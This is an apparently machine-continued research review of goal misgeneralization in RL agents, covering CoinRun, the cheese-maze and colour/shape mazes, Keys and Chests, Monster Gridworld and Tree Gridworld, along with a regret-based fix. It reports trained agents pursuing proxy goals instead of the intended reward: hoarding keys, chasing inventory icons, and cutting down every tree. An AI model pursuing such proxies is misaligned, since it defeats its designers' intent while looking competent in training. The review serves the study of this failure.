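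Trinh and colleagues then trained two programs, directly on the test levels, to decide when the expert should step in. One program received the game screen and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal representation of the screen and called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second program seemed to have learned to call the expert near ledges, with or without a coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

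That may go too far. A program trained for another purpose could easily have missed a faint signal, and the representation came from the network's next-to-last layer, which may already have lost information that doesn't affect the next move. Hilton and colleagues found their coin feature much earlier in a network, which they had trained ten times as long as Langosco and colleagues trained theirs. A CoinRun agent may well detect the coin early in its network but barely use it to choose a move.

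More recent work on the game has not resolved this. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mapped what five kinds of CoinRun agent attend to, but used only ten levels. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on 100 levels, it seemed to memorize how many steps remained, and its features responded to irrelevant parts of the background. Maps of agents trained on only ten levels may therefore reveal little about their goals.

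Overall, the coin probably altered the outcome in a few percent of test levels at most, and possibly in none.

### How little variety it took

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Placing it at random in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further.

That is a surprisingly weak correction. Armstrong and colleagues' agent missed the coin in about 41% of the levels where it had moved. If such levels make up 2% of training, an agent that ignores the coin loses about 41% of 2%, or 0.8%, of the reward it could have earned. The theorem about rare levels in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* applies when they are no more common than the margin of error that training leaves. In CoinRun that margin must have been small, since a loss of less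 than 1% was enough to shift most of the behavior. Hilton and colleagues' agent, which failed only about one level in 200, shows how small it can get. (The proxy proved more stubborn in the maze where the cheese always lay in one corner.)

Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin at random within the last 20% of every training level, in steps of 10% of the level's length. The resulting agents went for the coin wherever it was, including in parts of the level where they had never met one. Once moving right was no longer quite enough, they learned the intended goal rather than a modified version of the old proxy, such as running to the last fifth of the level and looking for the coin there.

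### How far "move right" is from "get the coin"

The behavioral distance was close to zero in training. In Armstrong and colleagues' test, it was at most about 41%, measured by whether the agent got the coin, because some of the failures may have been deaths that a coin-seeking agent would also have suffered. The figure also depends heavily on where the testers put the coins. It would be lower with coins on the ground along the usual route and higher with coins on high ledges.

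The reward shortfall is harder to state, because it requires the score of a random policy. Armstrong and colleagues' random program always moved right, which helps a lot in this game. If a truly random policy never found the coin, the shortfall would be 0.41. If it did as well as the program that always moves right, which is unlikely, the shortfall would be 0.92. The true value is somewhere in between, so the agent lost a good deal of reward but did better than random. The agent's score is an average over levels, in each of which it gets either the full 10 points or nothing. CoinRun has no negative rewards, so no goal could lead to a lower score than standing still.

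These two measures make the proxy look moderately distant. People can reasonably disagree about the conceptual distance.

The proxy can be described completely without mentioning a coin. The intended goal is complete when the character touches the coin, but the proxy is never complete, and the agent ran on through the wall. DeepMind's agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. A near miss would be, for example, an agent that chased anything round and yellow, or took coins only when they lay next to walls. Instead, the agent jumps at the wall and does not turn around for the coin behind it, which is within reach and worth 10 points. These results match the gross-divergence expectation.

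One argument for calling the two goals close is that the intended goal included a location. The paper that introduced the game says the goal is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". Moving right leads to the end of the level, which in the original game was enough to get the coin. On this view, moving the coin changed the task, and the agent kept pursuing the original location without the coin.

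The proxy was also easy to guess by looking at a few training levels and asking what else would earn the reward. The obvious answer was "go right", and Langosco and colleagues built their test around that possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the learned goals of powerful systems to seem alien and be hard to predict, but this one was neither. Its exact form was harder to find, and it took a special wall to show that the actor was following a direction rather than heading for a place.

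Armstrong and colleagues' method for repairing the agent gives another reason to think the proxy goal was close to the intended one. The method compared the original training data with unscored pictures from 50 test levels and produced two guesses about what the reward had been for, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After that choice, 100,000 more steps of training, a two-thousandth of the original amount, raised the share of levels in which the agent got the coin from 59.13% to 71.70%. The agent evidently already had most of the skills it needed to pursue the coin, as Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires.

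The proxy is conceptually far from the intended goal, even though it came from an obvious regularity in the training levels and a small change to those levels prevented most of the failures. A player who wanted the coin and had only ever found it at the right-hand end would also set off to the right, but would stop on seeing it halfway. The agent heads right without stopping for the coin, so its goal isn't about the coin. The extra training and the varied levels show how easily a CoinRun agent can be trained to pursue the coin. This bears on the near-miss expectation mainly because that expectation implies better data will fix such errors, but it doesn't make "move right" a version of "get the coin".

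## Maze agents: a corner in place of cheese, a color in place of a shape

Through much of a CoinRun level, an agent makes the same moves whether it is trying to go right or get the coin. A maze separates two targets more clearly, because at some fork the agent has to turn toward one and away from the other. Langosco and colleagues ran two maze experiments. In the first, the agent could go to an object or a place. In the second, it could go to either of two objects, each sharing one feature with the object it had learned to reach.

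### Cheese in the corner

The agent is a mouse that navigates a new computer-generated maze in each level and earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese. The original game puts the cheese at a random spot, but Langosco and colleagues put it in the upper right corner of every training maze. They gave the agent as much training as the CoinRun agent. When they then tested it in mazes with the cheese at random spots, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner.

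Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later examined a series of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network trained with cheese only in the corner square did not pursue cheese outside the corner area. Its behavioral distance from the intended goal is therefore close to 100% in mazes where the cheese and the corner lie in different directions. Its reward shortfall is about 1, or slightly more. As with "move right", one can describe the proxy goal completely without mentioning what earned the reward.

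Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese anywhere inside a square region in that corner, from 1 to 16 cells wide. Agents trained with wider regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because location had become an imperfect guide to the cheese. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels had been enough to remove most of the problem.

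The difference may lie in which strategies the extra variety ruled out. In a region five squares wide, an agent that walked to the exact corner and stopped would often have missed the cheese, so these agents must have learned something about cheese. But the rule "head for the corner region, then look for the cheese" would have worked in every training maze. In CoinRun, by contrast, a moved coin could be anywhere in the level. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's CoinRun agents trained with the coin only in the last fifth of each level and still pursued it everywhere, even though "run to the last fifth, then look" would have worked just as well in training.

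### Two pulls in one network

Mini and colleagues focused on a network trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five region. They ran it in 10,000 new mazes and kept those where the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square, so that the mouse had to choose between them. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one direct route to each place. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

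A network trained only on mazes with cheese in the corner region usually still reached cheese placed elsewhere. When it didn't, it generally headed toward the corner, though it sometimes stopped before getting there.

The mouse's choice was partly predictable. Mini and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that estimated the chance of reaching the cheese from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and along the maze's path. The model was right in 82.4% of the mazes, compared with 71.4% for guessing "cheese" every time. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was greater. The distance from the cheese to the corner contributed most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage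 point.

The straight-line distance from the fork should not matter to an agent that is only trying to get the cheese quickly, since a mouse can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse pursue it, although they are less sure of this effect than of that of walking distance. They also checked thirteen networks trained with cheese in regions from 3 to 15 squares wide. In every one, including the network trained with the widest region on a 25-by-25 grid, the mouse was less likely to pursue cheese that was far from the corner.

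The researchers then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network holds its information in 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. They inspected pictures of these grids and picked out eleven with high values where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected the mouse's choices, they replaced the channels' values with ones recorded in another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's location, along with some other information.

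The researchers could also redirect the mouse without retraining it. They changed only one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, setting a number in one of the eleven channels to a high value. The mouse then often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

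Another set of edits showed that the mouse's attraction to the cheese and its attraction to the corner can be adjusted separately, but only partly and only in one direction. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and took the difference. Subtracting this difference while the mouse was running made it much less likely to go for the cheese, usually as if the cheese were hidden from view. They computed a similar difference for the corner, and adding it made the mouse more drawn to the corner. Making both edits at once produced both effects. But adding the cheese difference did not make the mouse more drawn to the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it less drawn to the corner.

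### How far is a mixture from the intended goal?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. This makes it hard to say how far "its goal" lay from the intended one.

The behavioral distance is 28.6% in the mazes where the mouse had a choice, which were about half of the 10,000. In most of the others, the cheese lay on the way to the corner or inside the familiar region. If the mouse got the cheese in all the other mazes, the distance over all 10,000 was about 15%. In the mazes where the mouse had a choice, the reward shortfall is 0.29 if a random policy would never find the cheese, and 0.57 if it would find the cheese half the time.

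These averages combine two kinds of behavior and don't accurately describe either. The mouse usually acts as its designers intended when the cheese is close to both the fork and the corner, but when the cheese is far from both, it often acts like the agent that never pursues distant cheese.

Conceptual distance has a similar problem, because two descriptions of the network fit the mouse's choices at the forks about equally well. In the first, the network has two goals and a rule for choosing between them. One goal is exactly the intended one, and the other has nothing to do with cheese. In the second, the network has a single goal, "get the cheese, unless it is too far away", which is a clear near miss because it is the intended goal with a limit on its range.

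The evidence from inside the network favors the view that the mouse has two separate goals, the cheese and the corner. A limit on cheese-seeking would explain why the mouse sometimes leaves the cheese alone, but not where it goes instead. When Mini and colleagues took the cheese out of the maze, the mouse still tended toward the corner, and they could strengthen that tendency without restoring or removing its interest in cheese.

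Even so, the pattern of mistakes fits the near-miss expectation. The network did as intended in most new situations, and its failures clustered where the cheese was far from the corner. Placing the cheese across a wider region in training made these failures rarer, to the point that the agent usually fetched distant cheese instead of ignoring it. The proxy goal itself, "go to the corner", fits the gross-divergence expectation because it is unrelated to cheese. A system can evidently learn the intended goal and an unrelated one together, and the harm then depends on which goal it follows in the situations that matter.

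### A yellow gem or a red line

In their second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues removed location as a clue by training the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. It seemed to have learned to reach yellow objects rather than lines.

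Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, which can't be determined from the reward. The reward correctly measured whether the agent had reached a yellow line, but neither test object is one. A person used to fetching yellow lines would also have to ask which object to bring if the only choices were a yellow gem and a red line. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems.

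The reward shortfall therefore depends on which goal was intended. Suppose a random policy reaches each object first half the time. If lines were the intended goal, the agent got the right object in 11% of trials, and its shortfall is 0.89 / 0.5, or about 1.8. If yellow things were the intended goal, the shortfall is 0.11 / 0.5, or about 0.2. The agent behaves the same way in both cases. The experiment demonstrates underspecification well, but it can't show how far a proxy strayed unless someone specifies the intended goal.

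In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) set out to repeat the experiment and found that the agent could not always see the objects. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the image to 64 by 64 before the network receives it. In the shrunken image, the lines vanished completely about half the time and the gems about a fifth of the time. Otherwise, an object was reduced to one to four colored pixels, too few to show much of its shape.

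Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the 89% relatively weak evidence for this reason. A rough calculation suggests that it is still some evidence of a preference for the gem. If the objects vanish independently, and the agent goes to whichever object it can see and picks one at random when it can see neither, an agent with no preference would reach the gem first in about 65% of trials. An agent that always preferred the gem would do so in about 85%, which is much closer to the observed 89%. But the agent tested had often had to search for a line it couldn't see, and the lines it could see appeared to it as tiny smudges of yellow.

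### Red, green and blue

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a cleaner version of the test, using objects in pure colors. Their mazes were only five squares wide and had no dead ends, so the objects stayed visible and the agent could nearly always reach one without crossing the other. Training an agent took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than a thousand.

The researchers started with 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values and the mazes it trains on. All learned to reach a yellow line. Even an agent heading straight for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object in 80% of the mazes as a full preference. Offered a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as before, though several had no preference.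 When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

Learning to follow color instead of shape would not by itself explain why the agents preferred a green line to a red one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how a computer stores an image, as three separate grids of brightness for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green.

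| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | bright | bright | dark |
| Yellow gem | bright | bright | dark |
| Red line | bright | dark | dark |
| Green line | dark | bright | dark |

A network can find the yellow line by using the red grid, the green grid or both, and training does not favor any of these options. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect a yellow gem against a black background but not a red line, so it goes to the gem and appears to prefer color. If the red line is replaced with a green one, the agent can detect both objects. If it then picks the line, it appears to prefer shape, even though its goal is the same in both tests.

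To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents in mazes with plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if some networks used both grids. An agent's preference for green lines over red ones accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line (R² = 0.56), a strong relationship but weaker than the researchers had expected.

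One of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments goes against the explanation. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears only in the red grid. Because these agents had to use that grid, the researchers expected them all to pick a yellow line over a red gem. About half went for the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three grids, and tested each agent on eleven pairs of objects. A few agents behaved unlike any of the others. Two seemed to ignore the blue grid. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but strongly favored purple lines. One pairing, a white gem against a yellow line, came close to the original question of color versus shape, because the gem had exactly the right color, while the line had the right shape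 and was bright in two of the three grids. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred the gem.

### Was it ever color over shape?

The goal that many of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents learned is better described as "reach the line that is bright in this grid", where the grid varies from agent to agent. That is conceptually close to "reach the yellow line", because it keeps the shape and one of the two components of the color. "Color over shape" describes what the original agent did when it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, not the goal these agents learn. The agents seemed to have forgotten about lines mainly because many of them couldn't detect a red one.

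Brown and Young found the opposite preference in their maze agents. They tested each of 108 agents on 276 pairs of colored shapes. The agents mostly pursued objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape generally mattered more than color. Crosses had the strongest effect and the color black the weakest. Each square of their mazes filled 16 by 16 pixels, which gave the network a proper shape to learn from, whereas a square in Langosco and colleagues' mazes could be two or three pixels wide.

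Each agent's preferences were also largely consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in pairs left out of the calculation. They were right for 89.73% of those pairs. They also fitted a model to predict preferences from training history alone. In that model, training on one object raises the value of other objects according to how similar they are to it. If agents in general worked this way, their proxy goals would tend to resemble the intended ones, at least in the features the network picks up.

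Brown and Young trained 96 of the agents on a second goal after the first. These agents still placed some value on features of the first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. Someone who knew an agent's whole training history could largely predict preferences that would seem strange given only its latest goal. However, Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show how much can depend on the seed.

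In the line and gem case, identical training produced agents that could all reach yellow lines but had different proxy goals, so the training set-up alone did not determine how far a proxy goal strayed. Most of these goals were close to the intended one. A few were so odd that the researchers could describe them but not explain them.

### Making the rare mazes count

Developers could avoid much of this by training on mazes where the candidate goals require different moves. They would first have to find such mazes, which may be rare among those a training program generates. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a way to find them automatically.

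The proposal rests on a comparison between two theorems. According to one, standard training, which aims for the highest average reward, may produce an agent that pursues the proxy goal if mazes that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one are no more common than the training's margin of error. This theorem also bears on CoinRun.

The alternative is to minimize the worst regret. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets in a maze and the most that any agent could get there. A second program, the adversary, picks the training mazes in which the agent's regret is greatest. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't, so the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere, however rare they were to begin with.

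The second theorem is that this works in the ideal case. An agent that plays every maze perfectly has zero regret, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret within a small margin of zero, the agent's regret is within that margin for any mixture of mazes, including the one it meets after training. The proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the maze, that the adversary can produce mazes that separate the goals, and that the reward is still correct in those mazes. The last two are strong assumptions outside a game.

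It matters that the adversary selects mazes for high regret, not just low scores. When the researchers tried one that selected for low scores, about 80% of the mazes it collected in most runs had unreachable cheese. No agent can do better on such a maze, so its regret is zero, and the agents trained this way did not become capable at all.

To see how real training methods compare, the researchers built new versions of the two maze experiments on a 13-by-13 grid. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese lies on a dish in the ordinary training mazes, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The researchers varied the share of training mazes where the cheese was away from the corner or dish, trying zero, values from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and all. They then tested the agents in mazes where the cheese was away from the corner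 or dish.

With standard training, agents kept pursuing the corner until about 10% of the training mazes separated the goals, and the dish until about 1% did. Below these levels, the agents scored poorly on cheese but well on the proxy goal, so they could still navigate the mazes. Longer training helped a little with the dish. At a share of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped pursuing it when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of standard training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

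The regret-based methods needed far fewer separating mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of the mazes separated the goals, and some did so with less. The simplest method stores high-regret mazes and trains on them again. A more advanced one also creates new mazes by making small changes to the stored ones. When the researchers gave this method the exact best score for each maze, which a developer would not normally have, it prevented the proxy goal at every nonzero share of separating mazes they tried.

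When the original training set had no mazes that separated the cheese from the corner or dish, these methods had none to amplify, because the changes they made to mazes never created that separation. When the researchers allowed changes that did, the advanced method succeeded even without any such mazes to start with.

Agents that only partly succeeded were again mixtures, reaching the cheese in some positions but not in others. The researchers placed one trained agent from each condition in 122 copies of a maze that differed only in where the cheese was. As the share of separating mazes rose, the agent reached the cheese in more of the positions, though some agents still failed in certain ones. The proxy goal did not move gradually closer to the cheese as training improved.

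The researchers also deliberately biased the dish experiment. Its agents receive grids of ones and zeros instead of colored pictures, with one grid marking the cheese. The dish was marked in six identical grids to encourage the agents to rely on it and so produce a clearer case of misgeneralization. When the researchers marked the dish only once, even standard training was fairly robust with very few separating mazes. The extra copies added no information about the maze, but they made training much more likely to produce agents that pursued the dish. As with the red and green grids, the encoding of the picture helped determine which goal the agent learned.

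## Keys, shields and trees: a useful step pursued for its own sake

The mouse in the maze learned to go to the corner only because the designers kept the cheese there. In three other documented cases, the proxy goal came from a step that the intended goal required. One agent needs keys to open chests, another needs shields against monsters, and a third has to chop down trees to earn any reward. Each agent kept taking the step after it had stopped helping. This mostly caused a short delay in one environment and eliminated nearly all the reward in another.

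### How a step can become the goal

A goal is terminal if someone pursues it for its own sake, and instrumental if it is a means to something else. Money is instrumental for most people, but a miser treats it as terminal. A trained agent can also come to treat an instrumental goal as terminal, even though its designers rewarded only the end result.

Suppose an agent earns a point for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Early in training, it occasionally wanders into a chest while holding a key. The critic, the part of the network that forecasts reward, learns to predict more reward whenever the agent has a key. From then on, picking up a key raises the forecast immediately, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to the key more likely before the agent opens a chest. This happens even though the designers' reward is still correct and gives nothing for keys.

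Each key opens one chest, so valuing keys for their own sake can do harm only when there are more keys than chests. With 5 keys and 10 chests, the agent can use every key, but with 10 keys and 5 chests, five are useless. An agent trained only on levels with more chests than keys never has to learn when to stop collecting keys.

This account is plausible but unconfirmed for the agents below, because Langosco and colleagues examined the critic only in CoinRun. They do cite earlier work that gives a reason to expect such proxies. In that work, agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when researchers trained them on a proxy. A learner that can't plan far ahead may do better by gathering keys than by trying to work out the best route to every chest.

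### Keys and Chests

Langosco and colleagues tested this in a maze game called Keys and Chests. The agent collects keys by walking over them, and they appear in an inventory in the top right corner of the screen. If the agent has a key when it walks into a chest, the chest opens and one key is used up. The agent earns reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

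In the test mazes, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use at most half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory, leaving chests unopened. This suggests it was pursuing anything that looked like a key, whether or not the object could open a chest.

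Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. An agent that only collected keys would have earned nothing in training. The proxy was therefore never a perfect substitute for the intended goal, unlike the corner for the cheese, but it worked well enough in mazes where chests were plentiful.

The agent's average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes. Picking up spare keys doesn't in itself reduce the number of chests an agent opens, so the lower reward means either that the agent left chests unopened or that the test mazes had fewer chests it could have opened.

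*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which also rebuilt the cheese mazes, includes a version of this game on a 13-by-13 grid. Ordinary training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, agents misgeneralized unless at least about 10% of the training levels had many keys. To check whether the agents were hoarding keys or just lost, the researchers counted the keys they carried, since an agent needs at most three keys to open three chests. Agents from the training conditions that produced low scores also carried more keys.

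Collecting several keys first can still be a good choice. If a second key lies two steps off the route, fetching it slightly delays opening the first chest but may save a long walk back. To find the best possible score in a level, the researchers' program had to compare 21,600 orders of collecting three keys and opening three chests.

That difficulty also undermined the study's regret-based training methods, which need an estimate of the best possible score. Without the exact score from the program, the methods used the highest score any agent had reached in the level during training. When chests were rare, agents seldom reached a high score by luck, so the estimates were unreliable. The more advanced of the two methods then did worse than standard training.

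### What a detour costs

When an agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, a reward that arrives d steps late keeps γ^d of its value. Both versions of the game used γ = 0.999 in training, so if hoarding delays a chest by 20 steps, the chest loses about 2% of its value. With γ = 0.99, it would lose about 18%. If the agent never opens the chest, all of its value is lost at any discount.

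In the rebuilt game, an episode lasts at most 128 steps. A chest opened on the last step is worth about 88% of one opened on the first, so delay alone can reduce a chest's value by at most about 12%. Any larger loss must come from unopened chests.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* suggests writing the proxy goal as a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest. This is the intended goal when η is 1, and it gradually becomes pure key collecting as η falls. The formula can be used to estimate how much weight on keys leads to hoarding. Suppose a useless key lies 20 steps out of the way. Fetching it earns 1 − η but delays the next chest, which lowers that chest's value by about 0.02η. The detour is worthwhile once keys carry about 2% of the total weight, or about 6% if it delays three chests.

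An agent whose goal is 90% about chests could therefore make a 20-step detour for every spare key. "Collect as many keys as possible" would describe its behavior quite well, but would make its goal sound much further from the intended one than it is. Chasing the inventory is harder to explain with a small weight on keys, because the agent gave up chests altogether.

### A step the agent can repeat forever

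*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a simple example to show that an agent can also lose everything by putting a small weight on the means. The paper studies reward functions that are themselves wrong because they reward useful steps as well as results, so this is not goal misgeneralization. But an agent that acts on such a mixture will lose the same amount however it came to value the steps.

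The example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step. If it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental state, where the reward is −1 and it can stay or move on. If it moves on, it reaches the terminal state, collects a large reward M, and returns to the common state.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. An agent that always moves on earns an average of 0.97 per step. Now suppose the agent mistakenly values the instrumental state at 5, a twentieth of the real prize. Under these mistaken values, always moving on averages 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state averages 5. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true average is −1, the worst possible result.

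Marklund and colleagues attribute this to two features of the environment. The agent can't collect the real prize often, and it can return to a valuable but poorly rewarded intermediate state as often as it likes. They point to a real example in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. Researchers had trained the agent on a reward function learned from human feedback, which gave some reward for getting partway. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

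In Keys and Chests, each key disappears from the maze when the agent takes it, so the agent usually runs out of keys to collect and can turn to the remaining chests. But it can never reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, so when it chases them, it has no natural point at which to stop and leaves the remaining chests unopened.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues built Monster Gridworld, where collecting shields stops being useful partway through an episode, largely because the agent has used them to destroy the monsters. The world is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. Picking up an apple earns 1 point, and picking up a shield earns nothing. Running into a monster loses the agent 1 point unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The agent can't rely on running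 away, because monsters sometimes move twice in a turn and so are faster than it is. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. They used ten random seeds for each length, discarded the best and worst agents, and ran each of the others for 100 episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely saw shields become useless. In the 200-step tests, the agents often destroyed all the monsters. The agents trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting many shields and ended up with fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes.

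According to Shah and colleagues, a range of goals would have done well in the short episodes, from the intended goal, which puts shields ahead of apples only when monsters are present, to a fully misgeneralized goal, which always puts shields first. The 25-step agents were in the middle. After the monsters had gone, they collected fewer shields and more apples than a fully misgeneralized agent would, but they didn't switch to apples completely.

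The training data contained the information needed to choose the intended goal. The agents earned points for the apples they ate and none for picking up shields. But situations without monsters were so rare that an agent could handle them badly and still score well.

Longer training episodes solved the problem. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes, even though their test episodes were twice as long as their training episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random, which suggests they did so only by accident. Evidently the agents needed to spend enough training time in a world without monsters, but they didn't need full-length episodes to get it.

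### The last tree

The agent in Tree Gridworld, also by Shah and colleagues, lives on a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees. It earns +1 for each tree it chops down. Whenever fewer than ten trees are standing, a new one may appear in a random empty square, with probability

r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max)).

Here n is the number of trees standing and n_max is 10. The maximum rate r_max is 0.3 and the minimum r_min is one in a million.

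| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 by the formula, but the world is full | – |
| 5 | about 0.22 | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | about 0.09 | 12 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

Halving the forest slows its growth by only a quarter, but chopping the last tree almost stops it. In the long run, the agent can't chop more trees than grow. If it always leaves nine standing, it can harvest up to 0.29 trees per step, and if it leaves only one, nearly 0.09. Over a thousand steps, sparing the last tree is therefore worth up to 87 trees, while chopping it is worth one. Even an agent that heavily discounts the future should spare it, because with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the future harvest is worth almost nine trees now.

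The agent learns as it acts in this world, which never resets, so training and testing are not separate phases. At any moment, its past experience is the training data and its current situation is the test. The researchers ran 256 copies of the world at once for efficiency.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. As it became better at chopping, its reward rose and the forests thinned. Up to that point, chopping faster had always increased its reward, so its experience fit a range of goals, from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible. It then chopped down all the trees in most of the copies and received almost no reward for a long time.

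Eventually the agent learned to leave trees alone when only one to three remained, and both the forests and the reward recovered. By the end, it almost entirely ignored trees when six or fewer were standing and chopped readily when there were seven or more. Most copies then had between six and nine trees.

Shah and colleagues tracked this change with a score they call affinity. They placed the agent in a world for 200 steps, kept the number of trees fixed by replacing each one as soon as it was chopped, and counted how many the agent chopped. A score of 0 means it chopped as many as a random policy, and 1 means it chopped as many as a policy that always goes for trees. Affinity is calculated as 1 minus the reward shortfall, but using success at the proxy goal instead of the intended one.

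The forests could recover only because the minimum regrowth rate was slightly above zero. In a bare copy, a new tree takes a million steps to appear on average, but if all 256 copies were bare, a tree would appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps. When the researchers set the minimum rate to zero, the agent still cut down every tree, and the forests never grew back.

The published graphs show one randomly chosen run, and Shah and colleagues report that other seeds gave the same pattern. They did not release the code. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) presents a version of the environment rebuilt from their description, but its author had trained an agent only briefly and had not yet tried to reproduce the deforestation.

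The agent may have had the right goal and a false belief. It had little experience of sparse forests, so perhaps it was pursuing as much reward as possible and had no way of knowing that the trees would stop growing back. A person who overfishes a lake for the same reason doesn't have strange values. The case still meets Shah and colleagues' definition, which concerns only behavior and capabilities, because the agent could chop at different speeds and its behavior fit the goal of chopping as fast as possible. But the possibility of a false belief makes the case weaker evidence about what trained systems value, and the agent's eventual recovery could equally reflect a corrected belief or a changed goal.

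### Similar goals, unequal losses

In each of these worlds, the proxy goal can be described as a sensible rule with a missing condition. The table applies the three yardsticks, and its figures for Keys and Chests assume that a random policy would open no chests.

| World | Missing condition (conceptual distance) | When the agent acts differently (behavioral distance) | Reward shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
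| Keys and Chests | Collect keys only while chests need them | Once it has enough keys for the remaining chests | About 0.02 for a chest delayed by 20 steps, 1 for a chest never opened |
| Monster Gridworld | Put shields first only while there are monsters | After the last monster has gone | Partial |
| Tree Gridworld | Chop only while enough trees remain | When trees are scarce | More than 1 while the forest is bare |

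For Monster Gridworld, the size of the loss depends on how long the episode continues. Suppose the monsters are gone after 25 steps and the agent then spends half its trips on shields. It misses about half the apples it could have collected in the remaining 175 steps. Its shortfall over those steps is 0.5 if a random policy would find no apples, and 0.67 if a random policy would find a quarter as many as the best policy. With no monsters left, the agent can't lose points, so the worst it can do is collect no apples.

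The tree-chopping agent did worse than random because a random policy chops so rarely that the forest stays nearly full. If the best policy earned 0.25 per step and a random one earned 0.05, an agent in a bare world, earning almost nothing, would have a shortfall of about 1.25. The tree-chopping agent also left its world in a worse state than if it had never run, which hoarding keys or shields does not do.

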